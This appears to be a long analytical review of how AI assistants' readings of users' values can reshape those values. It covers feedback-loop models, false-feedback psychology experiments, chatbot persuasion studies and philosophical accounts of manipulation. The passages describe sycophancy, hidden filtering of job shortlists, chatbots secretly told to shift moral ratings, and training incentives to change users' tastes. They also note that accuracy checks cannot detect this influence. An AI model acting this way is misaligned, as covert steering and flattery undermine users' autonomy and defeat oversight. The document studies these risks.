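In the table, the assistant ends up at 5 unless Ana is extremely suggestible. But when *e* is 0.9, it needs about 17 rounds to get within half a point of 5, and it looks accurate in the meantime. In the first round it says 2 and she answers 2.3, so the visible disagreement is only 0.3 even though the error is 3. In general, someone who compares the reading with Ana's current answer sees only a fraction 1 − *e* of the error, so the more influence the assistant has, the more accurate it looks.

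The formula also assumes that *v*₀ never changes. If the assistant stopped responding after a year, Ana would go straight back to 5. Perdomo and colleagues assume more generally that deploying a model produces the same data no matter when it happens. That may be reasonable for a driver choosing a route, but it is less so for Ana if she has spent the year turning down freelance work and telling her partner that she wants security.

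Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model people whose responses depend partly on their past. In one of their examples, the next outcome depends on the previous outcome and the new prediction, each with weight *ε*. Retraining sets the new prediction equal to the previous outcome, which therefore counts twice, so the process converges only if *ε* is below 1/2, whereas the memoryless theory would have allowed anything below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, as a listener's taste in music might, but it establishes a weaker kind of stability. This requires only that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the sequence of models produced, so it doesn't limit where the listener's taste ends up.

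### When Ana and the assistant adjust to each other

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper from July 2026, do without a fixed *v*₀ altogether. Each simulated person has values *V* and a personal assistant with a reading *M*. At every step, the reading moves part of the way towards the person's values:

*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*)*M*(*t*) + *λV*(*t*).

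Meanwhile, the values move part of the way towards the reading:

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *α*(*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + other changes.

The *learning rate* *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but in the equations it is only the strength of the assistant's influence. The other changes are a little random exploration, a pull towards the average of the person's neighbours, and a pull towards *E*, the values that would serve the person best in present conditions.

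The paper does not ask what happens if those other changes are switched off, but the two equations settle it. Ana starts at 5, the assistant at 2, and both *α* and *λ* are 0.1. After one step she is at 4.7 and the assistant is at 2.3, and the gap between them keeps shrinking by a fifth at each step. To find where they meet, note that *V* changes by *α*(*M* − *V*) while *M* changes by *λ*(*V* − *M*). Multiply the first change by *λ* and the second by *α*, and they cancel. So the quantity *λV* + *αM* never changes, and when *V* and *M* finally agree, both must equal

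(*λV*₀ + *αM*₀)/(*α* + *λ*).

For Ana that is (0.5 + 0.2)/0.2 = 3.5. She and the assistant now agree, but half of the assistant's first mistake has become part of her values. With less influence and faster learning (*α* = 0.02 and *λ* = 0.2), her values and the assistant's reading meet at about 4.73. The share of the first mistake that she keeps is *α*/(*α* + *λ*), which is one half in the first case and one eleventh in the second. The starting reading makes a lasting difference. If the assistant had started with a reading of 6, she would have ended at 5.5 in the first case and about 5.09 in the second.

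Anything that steadily pulls Ana back changes this result. Suppose her work, her friends and her own reflection draw her towards 5 with the paper's default strength of 0.05. She and the assistant both end at 5, whatever the assistant's initial estimate, but the assistant slows the process. With *α* and *λ* at 0.1, the slowest-fading part of the error halves about every 31 steps, compared with about every 14 without the assistant.

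Whether a person's ranking is settled affects how long the assistant's mistakes last. If Ana's ranking is settled, something about her keeps producing the same answer, so an early mistake should fade. If it is unsettled, nothing draws her back to a particular answer, and the assistant's first guess can permanently affect her ranking.

### Changing surroundings

Tomašev and colleagues are mainly interested in what happens when *E* itself moves, because an assistant that learns from the past will pull people towards values that suited earlier conditions. For steady movement at speed *v*, they derive a constant lag between the person and the surroundings of (*α* + *λ*)*v*/(*λw*), where *w* is the strength of the pull from the surroundings. The gap between the person and the assistant settles at *v*/*λ*. With their default settings (*λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002), the formulas give these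 distances:

| Influence *α* | Person's lag behind the surroundings | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The last column should worry anyone who plans to monitor an assistant by asking users whether it understands them. At the default setting, the person lags twice as far behind as they would without the assistant's influence, and six times as far at 0.5, but the assistant describes them equally well in every row.

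Within the model, more influence always makes people worse off under steady drift, because the model equates a person's welfare with closeness to *E*. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this is a large assumption. If the surroundings were drifting towards cruelty or the loss of basic rights, a lag would protect people.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulate sudden shocks. After *E* jumps by 0.8, a population with a higher *α* takes longer to regain 90% of its earlier welfare, and recovery times rise steeply when *α* is above about 0.25 and *λ* is below 0.1. In a test with a jump of 1.5, people with *α* = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with *α* = 0.5 were still far from the new optimum and still using their assistants heavily when the run ended 120 steps later. The researchers describe these people as trapped, but they also prove that displacements in the model always fade eventually when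 the settings are positive. At the default learning rates, the slowest part of the error would halve about every 89 steps for *α* = 0.5, so much of the apparent trap is a very slow recovery.

A further term represents *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The chance that someone uses the assistant falls with their distance *d* from its reading, and sycophancy *s* hides part of that distance:

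P(use) = exp(−5(1 − *s*)*d*²).

At a distance of 0.5, someone with an honest assistant would use it about 29% of the time. If *s* is 0.8, that rises to 78%. The paper concludes that flattery makes it harder to escape an outdated reading, which is believable. In the simulated equations, however, how much someone uses the assistant affects their welfare but not how strongly it pulls on their values. Someone who stopped using it would still be influenced at the same rate, so the model probably overstates the influence of an assistant that people can see is wrong.

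### Evidence that the assistant has already filtered

In the DeepMind equations, the assistant observes Ana's values directly, whereas a real assistant observes things like her choices from a shortlist that the assistant itself wrote.

Suppose Ana would choose contract work 60% of the time from a list with equal numbers of contract and salaried jobs, and that her odds of choosing it are proportional to the ratio of contract to salaried jobs on the list. If contract work makes up only 10% of the list, she will choose it about 14% of the time, since 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) ≈ 0.14. An assistant that ignores how its own list affected her choices will conclude that she strongly prefers salaried work. If it accounts for the list, it will find that she picks contract work more often than its share would suggest, and it can recover the 60% figure. But if the list contains no contract work, she will never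 choose it, whatever she wants, so the assistant can't infer her preference from her choices.

All of this can happen without her values changing. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses "echo chamber" for a change in users' interests through repeated exposure and "filter bubble" for a narrowing of what the system shows them, and analyses the two separately. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed underlying preferences. Recommenders trained on choices they had already influenced made users behave more alike without making them correspondingly better off. The users who gained least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's.

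Filtered evidence does more damage when values can move as well. In a modified version of the DeepMind model, the assistant always sees Ana as one point less independent than she is, because its lists and their chats about money keep giving that impression. *α* and *λ* stay at 0.1, and her surroundings pull her towards 5 with strength 0.05. She settles at 3 and the assistant at 2, where the assistant's downward pull of 0.1 × 1 at each step balances her surroundings' upward pull of 0.05 × 2. Without the outside pull she would never settle, and would eventually slide by 0.05 a step until she reached the bottom of the scale. A small mistake that the assistant's own filtering renews at every step can therefore leave Ana two points less independent for good, while a single early mistake fades or gets diluted.

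The assistant may also filter what Ana learns about the world. Tomašev and colleagues model this by replacing part of the surroundings that a person perceives with the assistant's reading. If half of what she perceives comes through the assistant, her steady lag in their equations rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. Ana might not learn, for example, that several of her former colleagues now freelance and earn more than she does.

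When people and an AI learn from each other, their confidence can grow along with their error. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people and an AI system that are all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although the AI based it partly on that person's earlier estimates, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. With *N* − 1 people, the group becomes certain of something false if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is greater than 1, where *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, both relative to their own evidence. With 100 users, this happens if both values are above 0.1. With only Ana and her assistant, at least one of them would have to trust the other more than its own evidence. That is a demanding condition, but people do defer to software about themselves,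 as the man who gave way about his country's security seems to have done. The result applies only if there is a fact about Ana's values for the two of them to estimate.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish some users with a fixed bias from unbiased users in a different environment, however long the observer watches. The observer can tell them apart by making small, deliberate interventions. For example, Ana's assistant could put a few contract jobs back on the list.

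In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model will work for a whole population when it learned from a sample of people who had reacted to its predictions. Using German employment records, they show that their guarantee on the model's accuracy weakens as job centres act on its predictions for more people. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Something similar could happen with Ana, whose choices through the assistant might confirm its reading month after month while the choices she makes elsewhere, which it never sees, contradict it.

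### What could make these models fail

Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, but they chose the *α* of 0.1 themselves rather than measuring it, and their equations don't specify how long a step lasts. So 3.5 is not a forecast for Ana. The qualitative result is more robust, because any positive *α* lets agreement coexist with a displaced value. But if *α* were tiny compared with *λ* and with the forces that pull people back, the displacement would be too small to matter.

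The models also treat values as points in a space. This requires that a move from 5 to 4 be the same size as a move from 3 to 2, and that Ana's values always have a definite position. If the weight she gives her salary depends on how people describe the contract, she has no such position, and storing an average would misdescribe her. Movement along an axis also can't represent someone who keeps using the word "independence" but comes to mean something else by it, such as owing nothing to a bank.

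Another doubtful assumption is that influence grows in proportion to disagreement. In the DeepMind model, a reading three points off pulls Ana ten times as hard as one 0.3 points off. She might well reject the first and accept the second. In that case, the assistant with the most influence would be one that stayed close to her and was always slightly wrong in the same direction, while a crude early mistake would do little harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes react against influence, but their linear equations leave this reaction out.

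Finally, the 1954 argument guarantees a self-consistent reading only if small changes in the reading never cause sudden changes in the person, and people can change suddenly. Suppose Ana resigns whenever the assistant calls her cautious and clings to her job whenever it calls her independent. Either reading would become false once she heard it, so the loop would never settle, as in the example where the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

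## What happens when people are shown a reading of their own values

The models of the loop depend on *e*, the share of a reading's error that a person adopts, and nobody has measured it for an AI assistant. Psychologists have come closest by giving people false information about themselves and recording what they say afterwards. Most of these experiments concern opinions, which are less basic than values, and the researchers planted the errors on purpose, whereas Ana's assistant misreads her values by accident. Newer studies use real chatbots but differ from her case in other ways.

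### False feedback about people's own opinions

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. Many people did not notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*, and giving sincere reasons for a choice one never made is a form of *confabulation*.

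Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the same trick has lasting effects. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement, for example, proposed that the Swedish state take schools back from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had secretly moved two of these answers across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed with a policy now appeared to have disagreed. Everyone read the statements aloud and said what their answers meant, and half also had to give reasons. Everyone could change any answer by pressing a button. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week.

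People corrected 48.4% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. Within minutes, opinions on the accepted items had moved about 22 points further towards the false answer than opinions on the corrected ones. After a week, 41% of the accepted items were still on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 12% of unaltered items. A second experiment with 232 people gave similar results, with 47% of accepted items on the wrong side after a week, compared with 17% of unaltered items.

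These figures overstate the average effect of false feedback because they include only the altered answers that participants did not correct, which may have been the opinions they held least firmly. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the shift was 12.8 points within minutes and 4.6 points after a week in the first experiment, and 12.1 points and then 7.3 in the second.

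That is enough for a rough estimate of *e*. In the first experiment, the average answer started about 23 points from the midpoint, and the false answers averaged 25 points past it on the other side, so the typical error was about 48 points. People's answers shifted 12.8 points toward the false ones at first and were still shifted by 4.6 points after a week, so *e* was about 0.27 and then about 0.10. The second experiment gives about 0.24 and 0.14. If Ana responded like this, a reading of 2 would pull her from 5 to about 4.2 that day and leave her at about 4.6 or 4.7 a week later. But participants saw each false answer only once. An assistant can repeat itself, and Strandberg and colleagues expect that extra arguments for the new position would move people closer to it, although they did not test this.

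Giving reasons seemed to make the change larger. When Strandberg and colleagues pooled both experiments, opinions on accepted answers moved about 10 points further in the group that had to explain them. A week later, the estimated shift was about 20 points in that group and about 10 in the other. Like the first result, this one is weakened by covering only the answers that people accepted. Across all altered answers, having to give reasons added only about 3 points, which could be chance. Explaining an answer may have helped some people notice that it was wrong while moving others closer to it. Consistent with this, among people who eventually corrected an answer, those who took longer to do so moved further towards the false one. The researchers had the informal impression that these people often began to argue for the false answer before rejecting it.

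Strandberg and colleagues explain the shifts by *self-perception*, the idea that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as they infer other people's. Someone who half remembers agreeing with a policy, and now sees a record of having disagreed, has two conflicting pieces of evidence. Weighting them equally would shift the person's attitude by about half the error, which is roughly what happened with the accepted answers. On this account the participants were fairly reasonable, since a form people filled in ten minutes ago is normally good evidence of what they think.

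If so, Ana has less reason to trust her assistant than these people had to trust their own forms. She knows that "security matters more to you" is software's interpretation, and she can discount it. The difference shrinks if the assistant quotes her own messages about income insurance to support this interpretation, because then she is looking at a record of her own behaviour.

### A false summary of someone's politics

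Two earlier studies from the same laboratory are more relevant to how people respond to readings of their values. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, including some about general principles, and participants accepted more than half of the reversals. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so the study could not show whether anyone's moral views had changed for longer than the interview.

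*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment during the 2010 Swedish general election. The experimenter asked people in Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote, and then for their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of the participants, the experimenter used sleight of hand to replace an average of 6.8 answers. When participants explained some of the false answers, they corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers on the sheet into a score showing which coalition they favoured.

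That score is an interpretation of the participant, and the experimenter showed it to them. For 92% of participants, the score contradicted their stated voting intention or, if they had been undecided, their real answers. All of these people endorsed it. Their voting intention then moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale, compared with a shift of 1.7 points among 47 people who received an accurate score. More lopsided scores tended to produce larger changes.

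Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the participants were open to changing sides, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. This happened in a single conversation, which ended with the experimenter explaining the trick. The study shows that people will accept a false summary of their views and briefly change which coalition they say they support.

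### An AI's portrait of its own users

Yun and colleagues are the only researchers here who showed people an AI's sincere reading of their values. Their chatbot, Day, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and posed as a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, each sent it about 159 messages over 24 days on average. A language model later answered the values questionnaire on their behalf, giving every score a confidence level and a short justification written in the first person as the participant.

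The model's scores for the 19 values in the questionnaire correlated with people's own scores at about 0.58, where 1 would mean that both sets put the values in the same order. The scores matched exactly 30% of the time and were within one point of each other 64% of the time, compared with 44% for two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6. Agreement was especially poor on how much participants cared about the security of society. The model also tended to overestimate how much they valued making their own decisions, so Ana's assistant, which underestimates her independence, makes the less common error.

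In the interviews, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own questionnaire and which from the model. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from their questionnaire, and five preferred the model's. They saw the labels and read the model's justifications only after choosing.

P6, the participant who gave way about his country's security, was one of the 15. He picked his own chart when he could see only the charts, but began to doubt his answer after reading the model's fluent explanation, which treated his silence on security as indifference. He was not simply gullible, though, as he also said that the model had picked up a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of.

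Other participants pushed back. P1 laughed when the model cited a cheap kebab as evidence that he did not care about wealth. P19 rejected the model's score of 5 for wanting power over people, which it had based partly on his habit of teasing the chatbot to see how it would react. P9, who had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, thought the model's score of 2 was partly fair because she cared but was doing little about it. The reading helped her separate caring from acting, which the questionnaire had not distinguished, without having to give up the value.

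Yun and colleagues report that the justifications often reshaped people's opinions of themselves, sometimes by exposing a misread question and sometimes by being too persuasive. But they did not count how often each happened or repeat the questionnaire, so any effect on participants such as P6 may have been temporary.

### Chatbots that set out to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the lasting effects of an AI conversation. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot had secret instructions to change their rating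 for four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

The experiment tests persuasion rather than interpretation. The chatbot argued about particular acts, under orders to conceal its goal, and didn't tell anyone what they valued. Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgements of single cases, which are narrower than values in the sense used here.

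The chatbot's goal depended on the person's first rating. Above 5 it argued for leniency, below 5 it argued for strictness, and at exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. The average ratings moved as follows:

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
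| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and may even have grown. But the chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to go anyway. Suppose someone's rating of the manager varies between 6 and 8 from day to day. If she happens to say 8 on the first day, her next rating will probably be lower, whoever she has talked to in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. We can't detect it from the neutral condition in the table, because that condition's average started near the middle and had little room to regress.

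The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same problem. It counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for the acts the chatbot argued about, so regression looks like persuasion. In the neutral condition, rises and falls cancel out. The measure could therefore favour the persuasive chatbot even if it had no effect.

Teng and colleagues recognized the risk and split the neutral condition into acts that people had initially rated above 5 and below 5. Within the session, ratings changed more, in both directions, after the persuasive chats than in these matched groups, which is decent evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral group also fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting persuasion, but it also means that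 the gap between the groups was narrowing. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, but they do not report this comparison. Randomly assigning the direction of persuasion for each act would have avoided the problem.

The sample is also small, particularly for strictness, where only 26 people had a low enough rating and came back. Because the neutral chats were about other subjects, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from that of thinking about an act for five minutes. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that nobody noticed the manipulation, but people can notice that someone is pushing them and still like that person.

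### Writing help and everyday conversations

An assistant can also influence what people think by supplying their words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on societal issues even when the researchers warned people about the bias.

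Self-perception might also explain part of this, because someone who has just signed a paragraph has some reason to think they believe it. In these experiments the slant came from the researchers, but an assistant like Ana's could take it from its reading of her. If it drafts a cautious message to a possible client because it has judged her to be cautious, both she and the client will see a cautious message with her name on it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) covers how AI help changes readers' perceptions of a writer and the writer's views. This effect on readers matters for the loop because people tend to hold one another to the opinions they seem to have expressed.

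Outside the laboratory, the largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of the categories was *value judgement distortion potential*, meaning that a user hands a moral or personal judgement over to the AI. Typical cases involved Claude declaring someone's partner "toxic" or telling users what to prioritise in a relationship. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 2,100 showed severe potential, which would be about 700 in the sample, and about 1 in 70 showed mild potential. Users mostly sought these judgements themselves, asking what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answers with little resistance.

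These figures measure how often conditions favoured a change in someone's values, whether or not a change took place. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they had no record of what people valued before or afterwards. Their definition also assumes that each person has values that a judgement can fail to express. If someone has not settled how to rank their values, it is unclear what a distorted judgement would be distorting.

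In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them came back to say "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their values had survived, since they still had a standard by which the message was wrong. Someone whose values had shifted with the advice would not regret following it, so those cases, which matter most here, would not show up in complaints.

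Values and preferences can also shift without any reading or persuasion. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked with an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days, in a study run with OpenAI. Those whose conversations turned personal came to prefer talking to an AI about personal matters and became less inclined to talk to a human. In two shorter experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a human or an AI listener. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including people who had asked for a human. This is a change in preference, but if it lasted for years it could also affect how much people valued close friendship. The result also complicates measuring the effects of a reading, because simply using the assistant can change people.

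### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether Ana's assistant could change her values by misreading them in good faith, researchers would need to give people a sincere reading, measure their values again some time later, and compare them with similar people who received no reading. None of the studies here did all three.

| Study | Did people receive a sincere reading of their values? | When did researchers measure their views again? | Was there a comparison? |
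|---|---|---|---|
| Strandberg and colleagues | No, reversed answers about policies | After minutes and after a week | Yes, untouched answers |
| Hall and colleagues | No, a falsified political score | Within minutes | Yes, honest scores |
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Never | No |
| Teng and colleagues | No, arguments about particular acts | After minutes and after two weeks | Yes, but a poor one for the later ratings |
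| Jakesch and colleagues | No, slanted writing suggestions | Straight after writing | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Sometimes, but also much other advice | Never | No |
| Shi and colleagues | No, ordinary conversation | Over 28 days | Yes, between kinds of conversation |

Strandberg and colleagues leave it as an open question whether false feedback about people's values can change those values. They think that people who accept such feedback might become more altruistic or more patriotic. But they also cite research in which values changed only slowly, alongside major life events, or did not change at all.

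A sincere reading may have less effect than the false feedback did, because it isn't disguised as the person's own answer and people can ask what it is based on. But it is also likely to be partly right, which makes the wrong part harder to spot, and an assistant with a memory can bring it up for months. The present evidence doesn't show which of these considerations matters more, so the 41% from the first experiment can't be taken as the chance that an AI's misreading will stick.

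### Whether only weak attitudes move

A sceptic could accept every result above but argue that the opinions that changed were hardly opinions, and that real values would not change. People may have no fixed view on who should run the schools, and may simply repeat the last number they saw.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people had rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected, and at 56 for those they let through. They were most likely to catch an alteration when their original answer was confident and extreme. In the election study, people whose voting intention stayed the same had started out more certain of it. About half of the people the false score did not influence said they had always voted a certain way or belonged to one side. Teng and colleagues chose acts that people in a pilot study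 had rated near the middle of the scale, and average confidence in those ratings was between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9.

Still, people can hold a view with a confidence of 56. When the software left an answer alone, people gave nearly the same one a week later, with an average drift of only about 2 points. In the second experiment, people who described themselves as politically involved were no better than others at catching the alterations. In the election study, neither engagement nor certainty about one's political views made a difference.

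*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested the sceptic's idea more directly. The researchers asked 118 people how extreme each attitude was, how central it was to them and how committed they were to it. The participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. Extremity predicted which answers they corrected, but centrality and commitment did not. The extremity result may reflect the size of the change rather than the strength of the attitude. Moving an answer of 95 across the midpoint requires a bigger jump than moving an answer of 55, and a bigger jump may be easier to see. The election study is evidence against this explanation, since the alterations that people missed there were as large as the ones they caught.

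An attitude can be "weak", as the sceptic puts it, because the person doesn't care about the subject, or because they care a great deal but have never made up their mind. Strandberg and colleagues did not vary the wording of their statements, so people who gave the same answer twice may still have cared a great deal without having made up their minds.

The sceptic may well be right that a remark from an assistant won't stop Ana from caring about security or independence. But if she has never settled how to weigh one against the other, her attitude on that question is half-formed, and even the sceptic expects half-formed attitudes to change. How she weighs them will determine what she does about the next freelance contract.

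## Telling clarification from manipulation

A remark from Ana's assistant could help her decide how to weigh security against independence, just as a good question from a friend could. So the assistant didn't necessarily do anything wrong by changing her; that depends on how it changed her. Clarification works by means she could inspect and accept, while manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement. The distinction is hard to apply, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing or exploiting judgement, and partly because Ana may already have changed by the time she inspects those means.

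### Why accuracy can't draw the line

An AI's accurate interpretation of a person's values is no evidence that it left those values alone, because the interpretation can change them to match it. The opposite interpretation might have come true in the same way. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that an algorithm can always predict social events accurately, however its predictions influence them.

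People can also manipulate others with true statements. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, imagines a couple discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack, without saying anything false, reminds her of it so that she will be too anxious to argue. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe friends who want someone to drink less and know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. The articles are true and he already agrees that he shouldn't drink, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends hid that they were steering him. An assistant that has correctly worked out how much Ana fears debt could likewise choose a true remark that would stop her from calling a client.

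A false reading, on the other hand, may be harmless if the assistant offers it as a guess and Ana laughs it off. The evidence for a reading should still be accurate. If the assistant tells her that she has mentioned her mortgage in forty chats and freelancing in two, those counts should be right, even if she hasn't yet formed a ranking that the reading could match.

### What makes an influence manipulative

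The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, latest version March 2026) lists ten ways one person might get another to change plans, including guilt trips, nagging and making the other person doubt their own judgement. Philosophers have struggled to define manipulation in a way that includes these tactics but excludes innocent ones, such as dressing up for an interview.

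Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator affects someone's decision without their awareness, or in a way that defeats an assumption they can usually rely on. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a disgusting photograph, so the photograph isn't manipulative. It would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to put it there. This account fits Ana's filtered shortlist well, because she assumes that a list of job openings covers the main kinds of job available and has no reason to check.

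The account has more trouble with open pressure. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) uses a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The father hides nothing, but most people would call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that it isn't, and hold that someone who recognizes a guilt trip has either been coerced or given in to bad reasons.

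Klenk also objects that, on this view, a target who sees through a trick has not been manipulated. Manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim was, and governments might choose to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also condemning manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Their view has a bigger gap for AI, because it requires that someone intend to hide the influence. If Ana's shortlist lost its contract work because a ranking program used the stored 2, and nobody thought about telling her, then nobody intended to hide the influence.

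Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator can move. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator takes to be its ideal setting. Jack is manipulating because he knows that the layoffs have no bearing on the holidays. Describing a famine vividly so that a listener gives the suffering its proper weight is not manipulation, even though it works on feelings. By the same reasoning, the assistant may mention Ana's debts when they are relevant.

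This standard depends on the influencer's own beliefs, so a sincere person never manipulates, however wrong they are. Noggle accepts this even for a sincere racist who stirs up fear, and says such a person does a different wrong. But it means a company could push the 2 on Ana as hard as it liked without manipulating her, as long as its staff believed it.

Noggle has since developed a Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses its four main elements. The relevant mistakes include acting against one's own better judgement, so the account covers pressure as well as trickery (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An unsettled ranking makes the account harder to apply. If Ana had no ranking, coming to put security first is not in itself a mistake. But the assistant can still lead her into mistakes along the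 way, such as thinking that the evidence was stronger than it was or that she had settled the question years ago.

On Klenk's definition, manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. Klenk's example is Zaire, a marketing expert who had not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees advertisements for baby products and begins to have doubts, even though she knows exactly why she is being shown them. The definition suits software because a system can be indifferent in this way without anyone planning to manipulate. For example, a shortlist may be tuned only to get users to accept jobs, regardless of whether it shows them why a job would suit them.

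Klenk's account counts parents as manipulative when they get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because manipulation, on this account, is not always wrong. The account may also count an assistant as manipulative if it hides job advertisements from Ana until she finishes a project, even though she asked it to. But it doesn't cover one-sided argument. Suppose the assistant gives Ana five good reasons to put security first and deliberately leaves out every reason on the other side. It has taken great care to show her reasons for the conclusion it is promoting, so it hasn't been careless in Klenk's sense. Noggle's account handles this case better because it treats intentionally leaving out relevant information as one way to manipulate someone's beliefs.

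### Definitions for AI systems

All three accounts refer to what a manipulator intends or cares about, which is awkward when the influence comes from software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the idea into four parts that researchers might be able to measure:

- *Incentive*: influencing people would have earned the system more reward in training. On a diagram of causes and effects, a path runs from the system's action through the person's state to the reward.
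- *Intent*: the system's behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person would have been better off without the system's action.

This scheme covers cases that nobody planned. A video service that trains its recommender to maximise watching time may end up with one that lures people into long series, because people hate to abandon something they have put hours into. In Ana's case, suppose the company trains its assistant on how often users pick a job from the list. If the assistant's lists can make Ana's tastes easier to satisfy, it can get more reward by changing her tastes. That incentive exists even if the assistant never acts on it, and Carroll and colleagues expect it to matter more when training rewards results over a long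 period.

The scheme doesn't cover accidental influence. An assistant might keep reusing a mistaken 2 until Ana changes, even though it has no incentive to change her and no plan to do so. Influence is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and if researchers assess harm by comparing people with their earlier selves, every change looks like harm.

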